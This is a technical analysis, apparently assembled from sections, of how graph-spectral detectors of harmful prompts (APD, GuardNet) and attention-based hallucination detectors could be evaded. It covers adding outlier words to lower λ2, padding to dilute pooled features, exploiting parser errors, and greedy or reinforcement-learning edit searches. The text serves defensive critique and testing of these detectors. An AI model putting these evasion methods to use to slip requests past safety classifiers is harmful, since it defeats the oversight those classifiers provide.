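Fang and Fang use the unnormalized Laplacian and divide by the number of nodes, but their upper bound is √(2λ2), without Δ. A complete graph on 10 nodes, where every pair has an edge of weight 1, is a counterexample. The cut with the lowest ratio splits it into halves of five nodes with 25 edges between them, so the ratio is 25/5 = 5. Since λ2 is 10, this exceeds their bound of √(2 × 10), or about 4.47. Including the missing factor of Δ = 9 under the root raises the bound to about 13.4, and the inequality holds. The normalized form also holds, with h(G) at about 0.56 and a bound of about 1.49.

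Prompts can easily produce such graphs. For example, if every pair of words has a weight of 0.6, Fang and Fang's bound fails for graphs of 13 or more words.

The mistake doesn't stop APD from working, since its classifier learns from examples whether λ2 is useful. But it removes the paper's theoretical reason for expecting λ2 to be useful, and the correct inequality provides little reason to expect it either. A random split of a graph into halves already gives a ratio of around 1/2, so an upper bound on h(G) is informative only if it's below 1/2, which requires ν2 to be below 1/8. *A Linear Cheeger Inequality using Eigenvector Norms* (2014) also gives 1/8 as the value above which the classical inequality may not be effective. In a dense prompt graph, ν2 is close to 1, so the bound is uninformative.

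Nor does either inequality connect the two sides of a cheap cut with harmful and harmless content.

### Negative weights

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, but the usual facts about Laplacians assume nonnegative edge weights. A negative weight makes its term in xᵀLx negative, so the smallest eigenvalue can fall below zero.

The graph in the earlier prompt-injection example, which has three nodes and weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, has Laplacian eigenvalues of 0, 0.74 and 1.86. If the 0.3 becomes −0.3, the eigenvalues become −0.25, 0 and 1.65. A program that sorts them and takes the second-smallest now gets 0 and an eigenvector whose entries are all equal, neither of which carries any information about the prompt. The normalized Laplacian can also fail because it uses the square roots of the degrees, and enough negative weights could make a degree negative.

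Fang and Fang list the eigenvalues as starting at zero, but don't mention removing negative weights. Negative weights may be rare in practice, since the embeddings an encoder produces for words in the same sentence tend to be fairly similar. Setting them to zero would ensure the eigenvalues start at zero, but it would also delete some edges, so the designer would have to do it before training.

### What one edge can do

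Adding an edge of weight w between nodes i and j adds the term w(x_i − x_j)² to the sum xᵀLx. This term is between 0 and 2w because the squares of the x values add up to one. By Weyl's inequality, which limits how far adding one symmetric matrix to another can shift the eigenvalues, every eigenvalue of L rises by between 0 and 2w. The rises add up to exactly 2w, because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the node degrees and the new edge raises two of those degrees by w each. Removing the edge lowers the eigenvalues by the same amounts.

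For λ2 there's a sharper estimate. Let v be the Fiedler vector before the edit. Put v into the new sum, and the old edges contribute λ2 while the new edge contributes w(v_i − v_j)². The new λ2 is the minimum over all permitted vectors, and v is one of them, so

new λ2 ≤ λ2 + w(v_i − v_j)².

If w is small and λ3 is clearly larger than λ2, the two sides are nearly equal. The edges that change λ2 most therefore join words whose entries in the Fiedler vector differ most.

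In the baker sentence, deleting the baker–bread edge lowers λ2 from 0.586 to 0.382, a drop of 0.204. The estimated drop is 0.5 × (0.27 + 0.27)², or about 0.146. For deletions, the estimate is always low because the same inequality gives a minimum for the drop.

In 2006, Ghosh and Boyd's *Growing Well-connected Graphs* used this estimate to choose which edges to add to a network. Their largest test graph had 1,000 nodes, 5,517 edges and 2,341 candidates for new edges. The first 150 edges they chose raised λ2 to 0.041, and adding all 2,341 would have raised it only to 0.051. Randomly chosen edges raised it much less. An attacker who can change only a few edges would have the same reason to use the Fiedler vector to choose them.

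Adding a single edge can't raise λ2 if λ3 has the same value. For example, a star with one central node and three outer nodes has Laplacian eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 4. Adding an edge between two of the outer nodes changes them to 0, 1, 3 and 4, so λ3 rises by 2 and λ2 stays at 1.

The normalized eigenvalue ν2, by contrast, can fall when an edge is added, because the new edge also changes the degrees. In the star, the same edge lowers ν2 from 1 to about 0.77. Someone who tunes an edit for one form of the Laplacian therefore can't assume that the other form's eigenvalue will move the same way.

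### A sparse graph: two groups and a bridge

A small example graph has eight words in two groups of four. Every pair of words within a group has an edge of weight 1, and a single bridge edge, also of weight 1, connects the groups. A prompt about a bread recipe and a tax form could produce a similar graph if a single word linked the two subjects.

| Edit | λ2 | ν2 (normalized) |
|---|---|---|
| None (one bridge) | 3 − √7 ≈ 0.354 | 0.113 |
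| Add a bridge between two other words | 3 − √5 ≈ 0.764 | 0.232 |
| Remove the only bridge | 0 | 0 |
| Remove an edge inside a group, away from the bridge | 0.354 | 0.126 |

All three edits change one edge, but their effects on λ2 range from no change to a drop to zero, which means the graph is disconnected. The Fiedler vector explains the difference. Its entry is about 0.38 for the three words in one group that don't touch the bridge, and about −0.38 for their counterparts in the other group. Two such words in the same group have equal entries, so λ2 doesn't depend on the edge between them, unless further deletions make the group itself easy to split.

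For the second bridge, the estimated rise in λ2 is (0.38 + 0.38)², or about 0.585, and the actual rise is 0.410. Ghosh and Boyd derive tighter bounds that also use the other eigenvalues, which place the new λ2 between 0.540 and 0.816. Weyl's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.354, which is valid but far too loose to show how robust a sparse prompt graph is.

Normalization doesn't reduce the effect of editing a bridge. Adding the second bridge roughly doubles both λ2 and ν2, and removing the only bridge sets both to zero. Deleting the edge inside a group doesn't change λ2 but raises ν2 slightly, because it lowers the degrees of two nodes.

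APD's published description doesn't specify whether its graphs are sparse. If Fang and Fang keep only pairs above a similarity cutoff, the detector has another weakness. With a cutoff of 0.5, a change in similarity from 0.51 to 0.49 would delete the edge. If that edge were the bridge, a barely noticeable change in one embedding would reduce λ2 to zero.

### A dense graph: length and the odd word out

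If instead every pair of words has an edge of the same weight, every eigenvalue except λ1 equals the number of words times that weight. With 20 words and a weight of 0.6, λ2 is 12.

| Graph | λ2 | ν2 (normalized) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words, all weights 0.6 | 12 | 1.053 |
| 25 words, all weights 0.6 | 15 | 1.042 |
| 20 words plus one with weights of 0.3 | 6.3 | 1.026 |
| 20 words plus one with weights of 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.004 |

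Five more words of the same kind raise λ2 from 12 to 15, although the pattern of edges is the same. In a dense prompt graph, λ2 largely measures length, so an attacker can raise it by writing more. If the adversarial prompts in APD's training data were longer than the benign ones, part of the graph features' contribution could also have come from length. Replacing the graph features with a word count would show how much.

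To lower λ2, the attacker needs a word that has little in common with the others. The least connected word limits λ2 for the whole prompt, because λ2 can't exceed n/(n − 1) times the smallest degree, where n is the number of nodes. A word with a weight of 0.05 to each of the other 20 has a degree of 1, which limits λ2 to at most 1.05, 91% below the original 12.

Counting the budget in edges may make this look harder than it is, because replacing one ordinary word with the outlier changes 20 edges at once, each by 0.55. If all of a node's edge weights change by the same amount δ, the Laplacian changes by a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is nδ, here 21 × 0.55 = 11.55. Weyl's inequality therefore allows λ2 to fall by at most 11.55, and it falls by exactly that much, from 12.6 to 1.05.

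A word with a similarity of only 0.05 to all the others may never occur in real embeddings, because BERT's embeddings depend on context and even an odd word's embedding partly reflects the words around it. A less extreme weight of 0.3 would still cut λ2 almost in half. Researchers could test how low the similarities can go by inserting a few thousand different words into ordinary sentences and recording the lowest values.

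The normalized eigenvalue moves only from about 1.053 to 1.004 when the outlier joins. A classifier can magnify small differences, so the size of the shift is not by itself a strong argument for normalizing. Chung shows that ν2 is at most n/(n − 1), so dense prompts of moderate length may all have values in a narrow band around 1. If most prompts lie between 1.00 and 1.05, a shift of 0.049 covers nearly the whole band. A fair comparison would divide each shift by the spread of the feature across real prompts. Normalizing removes most of the effect of length, and that alone is a good reason to do it. It also discards the overall level of similarity, so twenty words with all weights at 0.9 have the same ν2 as twenty words with all weights at 0.6.

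A standard way to check how much a label depends on structure alone is to train simple classifiers on a summary of each graph that ignores the node features. In *Graph Label Alignment*, Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026) use a summary of 48 numbers, including eight based on eigenvalues and 20 general statistics such as size and density. They also train classifiers on the average of the node features, without any edges. On existing benchmarks, GNNs tend to do well where either the structural summary or the averaged features already predict the label.

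They also built a test in which both views are useless. The classes have the same graphs and the same collection of node features, and differ only in where the features sit on the graph. GNNs that pool all nodes into one vector did barely better than guessing.

The same problem arises in language. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same words and the same grammatical tree, so a detector that combines a spectrum with an average of fixed word vectors couldn't tell them apart. APD is less affected because it uses BERT's embeddings, which carry some information about who did the chasing.

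Fang and Fang haven't published a structure-only test of this kind. The closest result is APD's detection rate of 82.7% without its autoencoder, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the classifier then received only spectral features or the raw embeddings. The result would be strong evidence that structure (or length) helps detection if the classifier received only spectral features, but little evidence about structure if it received the embeddings.

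### When the Fiedler vector is unstable

APD also uses the Fiedler vector itself, and removing it lowered the detection rate from 92.3% to 89.4%. A small edit that hardly changes λ2 can completely change the direction of this vector.

How far it can turn depends on the gap between λ2 and λ3. The standard result is the Davis–Kahan theorem. As *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) explains, its bound grows in proportion to the size of the change and shrinks as the gap widens. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) gives a version that needs only the eigenvalues of the original matrix. For a Laplacian it becomes

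sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λ3 − λ2),

where θ is the angle between the old and new Fiedler vectors and ‖E‖ is the size of the change, measured by its largest eigenvalue (ignoring signs). The gap between λ1 and λ2 doesn't matter, because the vector of equal entries remains an eigenvector after any edit. For one edge of weight w, ‖E‖ is 2w.

In the graph with one bridge, λ3 is 4, so the gap between λ2 and λ3 is about 3.65. An extra edge of weight 0.1 can turn the Fiedler vector by at most about 6 degrees. For an edge of weight 1, the bound on the sine of the angle exceeds 1 and is useless, but adding the second bridge turns the vector by only 11 degrees. All its entries keep their signs, so the vector still separates the recipe from the tax form.

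The dense graph has no gap, since λ2 through λ20 are all 12. Any vector whose entries average zero is therefore a Fiedler vector, and the one a program returns is arbitrary. Lowering the weight between two of the words from 0.60 to 0.59 reduces λ2 only to 11.98, but it makes the Fiedler vector well defined, with 0.71 for one of the two words, −0.71 for the other and 0 for the remaining 18. Lowering the weight between two of those 18 words instead gives a Fiedler vector at right angles to the first.

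Weights in a real prompt vary, so the gap won't be exactly zero. But it may still be small, with many eigenvalues close together, and then swapping in an ordinary synonym could change which words the Fiedler vector separates. That would matter for APD, where this split is meant to help isolate the malicious words.

Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, prove a better bound for changes that are uncorrelated with the original matrix, such as random noise. This bound may describe innocent variation in wording fairly well, but an attacker chooses edits for how they relate to the graph. The classical bound is more reliable for such edits, and Tran and Vu note that it is sharp.

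Even a stable Fiedler vector is awkward to use as a classifier feature. It has one entry per word, so its length varies between prompts, and reversing all its signs gives an equally valid vector. Fang and Fang don't explain how they turn it into an input for their classifier. Sorting the absolute values would remove the sign ambiguity, but would also discard which word each value belongs to.

### Spectra of causal attention

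Some detectors compute eigenvalues from the attention weights inside a language model. In most such models attention is causal, meaning that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If row i of the attention matrix lists token i's attention weights, every entry above the diagonal is zero. Subtracting this matrix from a diagonal matrix of degrees leaves those zeros in place. The eigenvalues of a matrix with only zeros above its diagonal are its diagonal entries.

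*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) uses this shortcut in LapEigvals, a detector of false statements by the model rather than harmful requests. The paper defines a token's degree as the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens. Each eigenvalue is then a token's degree minus the attention the token gives to itself.

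These eigenvalues don't reflect how tokens connect to one another. This table shows two sets of attention weights for the same four tokens. Tokens 3 and 4 divide their attention between tokens 1 and 2 differently in the right half than in the left, but tokens 1 and 2 receive the same totals in both.

| Attention from | Left: to 1, 2, 3, 4 | Right: to 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
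| Token 2 | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.3, 0 |
| Token 4 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.1, 0.2 |

Both versions have the eigenvalues −0.4, −0.1, 0 and 0.033. The second-smallest is negative, so it can't be an algebraic connectivity. Averaging the matrix with its transpose fixes this by giving the edge between two tokens the same weight in both directions. The ordinary λ2 is then about 0.36 for the left version and 0.45 for the right.

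LapEigvals is a hallucination detector based on the hypothesis that hallucinations come from bottlenecks in the flow of information, which a graph's Laplacian can reveal. On trivia questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, it reached an AUC of 0.889, compared with 0.843 for the eigenvalues of the attention matrix alone, which are each token's attention to itself. The improvement comes from adding the average attention each token receives, so it can't be evidence of bottlenecks.

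In a later paper, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) draw the connection themselves. A token's "sink score" is the average attention it receives, and is meant to identify tokens that attract a lot of attention despite having little meaning. Their detector uses these scores directly, without a Laplacian, and outperforms earlier attention-based detectors in most of their tests.

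An attacker can easily calculate the effect of an edit from the diagonal form. If a later token gives δ more attention to token i, the eigenvalue for token i rises by δ divided by the number of tokens from i to the end. It is harder to find a wording that shifts the model's attention in the desired way.

Noël's hallucination detector for AI agents averages the attention matrix with its transpose, so its λ2 does measure connectivity. Any claim about the algebraic connectivity of causal attention depends on a step like this, which makes the matrix symmetric but discards the direction of attention.

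A valid spectrum doesn't guarantee a useful detector either. One of the single spectral features that Noël describes as near-perfect, a measure of how similar strongly connected tokens are, caught 213 of 217 hallucinated tool calls by Llama 3.1 8B. But it must also have flagged about 88% of the valid calls, because its precision was 23.6% and 21.7% of all calls were hallucinated. Its AUC was 0.541, which is close to chance. Combinations of features did much better. The best used five measurements from different layers, including λ2, and reached an AUC of 0.900 on Mistral 7B.

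## Whether rewording that keeps the meaning keeps the graph

Changing a sentence from active to passive keeps its meaning but can change many of the edges in its graph. If "The chef sharpened the knife" becomes "The knife was sharpened by the chef", a graph of the meaning stays the same, but a graph of the word order loses half its edges. How well a detector withstands rewording therefore depends on which graph it builds. APD and GuardNet build theirs from tokens, which almost any rewording changes.

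### The argument from structure

The case for structural detection rests on three premises, which its supporters rarely spell out:

1. Harmful intent leaves a trace in the structure of a prompt.
2. Rewording that keeps the intent also keeps the trace.
3. The classifier responds to the trace and not to something that happens to accompany it in the training data.

If all three premises are true, rewording alone can't get a harmful request past the detector. Fang and Fang present the first only as a hypothesis. Forough and colleagues come close to saying that the trace survives rewording when they write that GuardNet's grammatical edges "enhance robustness to adversarial perturbations".

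The shape of a single sentence's graph isn't enough to determine intent. "The gardener watered the roses" and "The vandal smashed the window" have the same word-order graph and the same grammatical tree, with different words at the nodes. Detectors such as APD also use the words, so the graph helps only if it adds information the words don't already provide.

A jailbreak that wraps the request in a story more plausibly leaves a trace in the graph, but the trace would come from the wrapping, which an attacker can change without changing the request. APD's graph features improve detection, but Fang and Fang don't report whether those features help with blunt requests or only with disguised ones. To test whether a detector is responding to the wrapping, researchers could check whether it flags harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping, such as an elaborate role-play that ends by asking for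 a bread recipe.

### One sentence in four graphs

An abstract meaning representation (AMR) is a graph of who did what to whom. The AMR of the chef sentence has three nodes: the sharpening, the chef as the agent and the knife as the thing sharpened. AMRs leave out articles and tense and don't distinguish active from passive, so both versions of the sentence have the same AMR.

A dependency graph joins each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In "The chef sharpened the knife", the arcs are the–chef, chef–sharpened, sharpened–knife and knife–the. The passive, "The knife was sharpened by the chef", adds two words, "was" and "by", and two arcs. Some parsers follow a grammatical convention that joins "chef" directly to "sharpened" and attaches "by" to "chef". Others follow one that replaces the arc chef–sharpened with chef–by and by–sharpened.

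| Graph | Active: nodes, edges | Passive: nodes, edges | Original edges kept | λ2, active → passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMR | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Dependency, "by" attached to "chef" | 5, 4 | 7, 6 | 4 of 4 | 0.382 → 0.322 |
| Dependency, connection through "by" | 5, 4 | 7, 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.382 → 0.260 |
| Word order | 5, 4 | 7, 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.382 → 0.198 |

(The table ignores the direction of edges and gives every edge a weight of 1.)

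Four of the six word-order edges in the passive are new, but λ2 drops only because the passive has more words. A word-order graph is always a single line of words, so its eigenvalues depend only on the number of words. Scrambling all seven words would leave λ2 at 0.198, but adding an eighth would lower it.

The rewording preserves more of the dependency graph. Under the first convention, the passive keeps every original arc, which supports the idea behind GuardNet's grammatical edges. But GuardNet connects every pair of tokens in a prompt this short (10 pairs in the active version and 21 in the passive), so the grammatical edges can't make it more robust here.

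AMR comes closest to making the second premise true, but some rewordings still change the graph. The graph of "The cook honed the blade" has the same shape as that of the chef sentence, but all three nodes have different labels. A detector that matches labels would miss the similarity unless it also accounted for near-synonyms, while one that ignores labels couldn't distinguish this sentence from the one about the vandal.

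### Parser mistakes

The graphs in the table are those a perfect parser would produce. A detector's parser makes mistakes, and a mistake can change the graph more than a rewording does.

In "The chef sharpened the knife with a whetstone", the phrase "with a whetstone" modifies "sharpened". A parser might attach it to "knife" instead, which would be correct for "with a wooden handle". This error moves only one arc but lowers λ2 of the dependency graph by 27%, from 0.306 to 0.224. Changing the sentence to the passive lowered λ2 by 16% under the first convention. GuardNet doesn't compute λ2 from its grammatical arcs, but these figures indicate how much the graph's shape changes.

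The language model behind the detector doesn't use the parser's output, so it will probably interpret a sentence correctly even when the parser gets it wrong. An attacker therefore benefits from any wording that only the parser gets wrong. A parser's average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk because the attacker chooses the sentences. If a parser attaches 95% of words correctly, the graph of a 100-word prompt already contains about five wrong arcs without an attack. A classifier trained on such graphs may have learned to tolerate scattered errors, but five errors chosen by an attacker could do more damage.

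Meaning graphs have the same weakness. Human annotators would give both chef sentences the same AMR, but a program that misidentifies the event or assigns a role incorrectly in one of them will produce two different graphs. Entity extraction, which G-Guard needs to link the turns of a conversation, can fail in the same way.

Researchers could measure how rewording affects the graph and the verdict by running a detector's parser on pairs of prompts with the same meaning, counting the arcs that change, and checking how often the verdict changes with them. Fang and Fang's results on 1,000 new attack prompts don't measure this, because the paper reports detection rates for separate groups of prompts and doesn't compare a prompt with its own paraphrase.

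### Attackers edit words, not edges

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), a software security paper, distinguishes between the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, and the feature space, which contains the numbers a classifier receives. For a graph-based detector, the prompt z is in the problem space, and a function φ turns it into the features x = φ(z), here the graph and its node features.

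A feature-space attack looks for a change δ such that the classifier gives x + δ the wrong label. A problem-space attack has to find an actual edit T of the prompt. The edited prompt normally has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for side effects that the attacker didn't ask for. Suppose the attacker wants to remove the word-order edge between "chef" and "sharpened". "The chef carefully sharpened the knife" does that, but it also adds two word-order edges, a grammatical arc and a node with its own embedding. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that side effects can either help or hurt an attack.

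They list four kinds of constraint on T, and all of them have counterparts for prompts:

| Constraint | For a program | For a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which code the attacker can add or change | Which words the attacker can add, remove, replace or reorder |
| Preserved semantics | The program passes the same tests | The model still provides what the attacker wanted |
| Plausibility | The code looks normal to an analyst | The prompt looks normal to a reviewer |
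| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives removal of unused code | The change survives spelling correction or other clean-up |

Plausibility probably matters less for prompts, because nobody reads most of them. A perturbation of the graph is realizable if some edit that meets these constraints would produce it.

Many of the edge changes in the graph literature aren't realizable in a prompt graph. A dependency graph of n words is a tree with n − 1 arcs, so an attacker can't add or delete an arc without also moving another arc or changing the number of words. In a similarity graph, the similarities constrain each other. Suppose "chef" and "baker" both have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to "cook". Each is then about 26 degrees from "cook", so they are at most 52 degrees apart, and their own similarity is at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. An attacker can't reduce it to zero while keeping the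 other two at 0.9. But the edge between "chef" and "baker" can still disappear if the detector only keeps edges above 0.7.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack requires a feature-space attack within the permitted changes. This helps defenders, because if no permitted change to the features alters the verdict, no rewording can either. The permitted changes must include everything that rewording can produce. They also prove that a feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker can realize every permitted change. Prompts generally don't meet that condition, as the tree and the similarity graph show. A successful attack on the edges alone is therefore only a warning until someone finds a wording that produces those edges.

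### How many edges one word changes

Studies of graph attacks often measure the attacker's budget in edges, but someone rewording a prompt edits words. The number of edges changed by editing one word varies enormously. The table shows the effect of inserting one single-token word in the middle of a prompt, with attention links counted separately in each direction.

| Graph | 20-token prompt | 100-token prompt |
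|---|---|---|
| Word order | 1 edge lost, 2 gained | 1 edge lost, 2 gained |
| Dependency (if the rest of the parse stays the same) | 1 arc gained | 1 arc gained |
| Similarity between all pairs | 20 edges gained, up to 190 reweighted | 100 edges gained, up to 4,950 reweighted |
| Top-32 attention | 40 links gained | Up to 132 links gained and 100 lost |

The similarity graph changes so much because the new word gets an edge to every other word and shifts the other words' embeddings. Encoders also split rare or misspelled words into several tokens, so one word can add several nodes.

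GuardNet's attention graph is complete up to 32 tokens. With 33, each token has 33 candidates, including itself, and keeps 32 of them. At most 33 of the 1,056 possible links are then missing, so the graph is still almost complete. With 100 tokens, each links to at most 32 others. Adding a token creates up to 32 links from it, and each of the 100 old tokens may replace its weakest link with one to the new token. Counting each replacement as one link removed and one added, up to 232 links change in a graph of about 3,200. The encoder also recomputes the attention among the old tokens, which can cause further changes.

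A statement such as "the detector withstands any five edge changes" means little unless it specifies the type of graph. In a dependency graph, five changes might be enough to insert five adverbs. In a word-order graph they are enough to insert only one word, and in a 20-word similarity graph they aren't enough to insert any. An attacker doesn't care how many edges change, as long as the request still works. Pierazzi and colleagues argue more generally that limits on the size of a feature change are less relevant in the problem space.

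### Lessons from malware detectors

The closest tested analogue comes from detectors of malicious Android apps. Many of these detectors build a function call graph, whose nodes are the program's functions and whose edges show which functions call which. The attacker has to change the graph by editing the code, and the app must keep working. The graph is also used for a similar reason, as its supporters expect it to capture what a program does better than surface features can.

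In *Structural Attack against Graph Based Android Malware Detection*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that inserts functions, deletes functions, adds calls and rewires calls. Each edit corresponds to a change in the app's code. In experiments on over 30,000 apps, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in feature space, and its success rate on real apps reached up to 100% in most cases.

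Rewiring replaces a direct call from function a to function d with a call from a to an intermediate function h, which then calls d. The passive does something similar under the second grammatical convention, where "sharpened" connects to "chef" through "by". Both changes remove a direct edge without changing the program's behavior or the sentence's meaning.

In *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) only insert calls that never run. They ruled out removing edges because they thought this would stop the app from working. The attack requires no knowledge of the detector's design and uses only whether each modified app passes. Across 32 detectors, it succeeded on 99.9% of apps on average, after about 7 to 19 rounds of queries.

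The attack increased the number of edges by 1.2% to 20.5%. Against a graph convolutional network, the target most like GuardNet, it needed 10.4% or 20.5% more edges, depending on how coarsely the detector grouped the functions. Inserting calls at random worked much less well. Li and colleagues ran 50 pairs of original and modified apps and found that they behaved the same. In the dependency graph of a 100-word prompt, the same percentage increase in arcs would take roughly one to 20 extra words.

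Some detectors looked much more robust than this until researchers tried stronger attacks. In *FCGHunter*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested their attack on 40 combinations of graph features and classifiers. It succeeded 87.9% of the time on average, and every time on one combination that earlier attacks either could not handle or evaded only 11% of the time. Those earlier attacks had failed more because they were weak than because the detector was strong. No published test of APD or GuardNet uses a comparable attack, so their good results may also overstate their robustness.

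*PhantomCall* (2026) attributes such failures to the way malware classifiers pool information from all functions without distinguishing the original ones from those the attacker added. The same explanation applies to GuardNet, which averages over all tokens. If someone doubles the length of a prompt with unrelated text, the original tokens make up only half of the average. Message passing complicates the calculation, and GuardNet may have learned to recognize padding, but nothing in the averaging step prevents dilution.

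Some differences between prompts and apps make evasion harder with prompts, and others make it easier. An app can contain code that never runs, but a language model processes every word of a prompt, so padding may affect the answer. It is also easier to test whether an app still works than whether two prompts mean the same thing. But a prompt's writer can replace, delete and reorder almost anything, which is far harder in compiled code. The success rates for apps therefore don't transfer to prompts, though they do refute the general claim that a detector is hard to evade because it uses structure.

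### What the classifier has learned

Even if harmful intent leaves a trace that survives rewording, a classifier may have learned an easier signal instead. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an example from malicious PDF detection. An attack revealed that one detector relied heavily on whether a file contained font objects, which have nothing to do with malice. The detector had looked accurate because fonts happened to differ between the malicious and harmless files in the data.

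APD's good result on multilingual attacks could come from a similar shortcut. If the harmless prompts used for comparison were mostly in English, a detector could do well by flagging non-English text. Fang and Fang don't report what languages those prompts were in. A better test would pair each attack with a harmless request in the same language, of about the same length and with the same kind of wrapping.

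Such pairs also allow a check in the opposite direction. A sound detector should keep its verdict when only the wording changes, but change it when a small edit makes the request harmless.

### When the request itself has changed

An edit counts as evasion only if it preserves the harmful request. For example, a toy detector that flags sentences about sharpening knives should flag "The chef sharpened the knife" but not "The chef bought the knife", even though their dependency graphs have the same shape. Changing the first sentence to the second isn't evasion, because the new sentence is no longer about sharpening.

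Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, make this distinction precise with a reference classifier that supplies the correct label before and after an edit. An edit is adversarial if the correct label stays the same and the tested classifier switches from right to wrong. If the correct label changes and the tested classifier sticks with its old answer, they call the classifier over-robust. For a detector of harmful requests, there are four possible outcomes after an edit:

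| | Detector still flags the prompt | Detector allows the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Request still harmful** | Correct detection | Evasion |
| **Request now harmless** | Over-robustness, a false positive | Correct decision |

A detector that flags everything is as over-robust as possible. In practice, an over-robust detector would block harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about history or safety.

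Gosch and colleagues measured the problem on synthetic graphs, where they could calculate each node's most likely class. In one setting, node features alone were enough to identify the class 68% of the time, and features and edges together were enough 92% of the time. Adding one edge to a node of the other class changed the correct label for 9% of nodes, and adding three changed it for 47%. Counting every such change of label as a successful attack, or every unchanged prediction as robustness, would therefore misjudge many cases. For one common GNN with weaker node features, 30% of the measured robustness was over-robustness, meaning that the prediction stayed the same after the correct label had changed. Under a stronger attack, the figure was 11%.

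These percentages don't apply to prompts, because the edges in the synthetic graphs help determine the correct label, whereas a request's words determine whether it is harmful. Prompts are probably closer to the synthetic graphs in which the node features alone identified the class 99% of the time. In those graphs, three added edges changed the correct label for only 2% of the nodes. But an attacker changes a prompt's edges by changing its words, and changing one word can make a harmful request harmless, or leave its meaning unchanged but cause the model to misinterpret it.

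Gosch and colleagues also prove that, for a node newly added to a graph, a classifier can in principle reach the highest possible accuracy while avoiding both errors. The proof assumes that training can find the best possible classifier. So resisting attacks doesn't require over-robustness, at least in their setting.

For prompts, the reference classifier would have to be a careful human reader, or a check of whether the model's answer still gives the attacker what the original request asked for. *DroidBreaker* (2026) changed about 330 components per Android app on average, 10 to 30 times fewer than an earlier attack, and checked whether the modified apps still worked. It reports each success rate both before and after multiplying it by the share of apps that did. Under the same scoring, if 80 of 100 reworded prompts get past a detector but only 50 of those 80 still obtain the requested answer,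 the attack has succeeded 50 times.

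## Evasion by adding and removing edges and nodes

Researchers usually test graph attacks by editing the edges directly, and many of these attacks leave the node features alone. The attacks' success rates therefore don't transfer directly to prompts, but they show how fragile graph classifiers can be when someone searches for their weaknesses. On random graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, about the size of a short prompt, an attacker who saw only the classifier's decisions cut its accuracy from 98% to 42%. Most of the defenses that researchers have retested against attackers who knew about them did little or nothing.

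### Searching for the best edit

The attacker starts with a graph that has adjacency matrix A, node features X and correct label y. A trained classifier f labels it correctly. The attacker looks for a changed matrix Ã that solves

maximize loss(f(Ã, X), y), where Ã differs from A in at most Δ edges.

The loss rises as the classifier moves away from the correct label, and Δ is the budget. For graph classification, *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) defines the loss as the sum of the scores for the wrong classes minus the score for the right one. For a harmful prompt, the loss is the detector's score for "allow" minus its score for "block", and the attack succeeds when it is above zero.

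The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the edit leave the correct label unchanged, which is harder to check. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines this requirement in two ways. If a perfectly reliable classifier exists, it must give the original and edited graphs the same label. If not, the attacker may change only a few edges, and only between nodes that were already close together. Even a strict limit on edge changes does not guarantee that a reworded prompt will still get the attacker a useful answer.

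Trying every combination of edits soon becomes impractical. A graph with 20 nodes has 190 pairs of nodes, and an attacker can add or remove an edge at each pair. There are about two billion ways to choose five edits. Checking them all would take more than two years at 39 milliseconds per check, the fastest time reported for GuardNet. With 100 nodes, the number of choices rises to about 25 quadrillion.

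A budget of one edge requires only 190 checks, which take about seven seconds. For larger budgets, a greedy search makes the best single edit, then the best second edit given the first, and so on, so five edits take at most 950 checks. Greedy search can stall when edits work only in combination. For example, a star graph with one central and three outer nodes has a λ2 of 1. Adding any one edge leaves λ2 unchanged, but adding any two raises it to 2, so a search that stops when no single edit helps would never reach 2.

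### Reinforcement learning against graph classifiers

Dai and colleagues built RL-S2V, a program that learns by trial and error which edges to change. At each step it picks one node and then another, and adds or removes the edge between them. In a 20-node graph, it scores about 20 nodes twice instead of 190 pairs once. After the last edit, the program receives a reward of 1 if the classifier is wrong and −1 if it is right, so it needs only the classifier's predictions.

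They tested it on random graphs with one, two or three disconnected pieces. A GNN called structure2vec had to count the pieces, and an edit was valid only if the number of pieces stayed the same. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on 1,500 test graphs, where guessing would give 33%. A "round" in the table is a round of message passing.

| Attack | Attacker sees | 15–20 nodes, 3 rounds | 15–20 nodes, 5 rounds | 40–50 nodes, 5 rounds | 90–100 nodes, 5 rounds |
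|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.2% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Random edits | Nothing | 92.3% | 97.7% | 85.7% | 82.8% |
| Gradient | Everything | 64.6% | 97.7% | 75.5% | 68.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | Confidence scores | 39.1% | 85.9% | 42.5% | 61.1% |
| RL-S2V | Verdicts | 41.9% | 91.3% | 49.5% | 64.7% |

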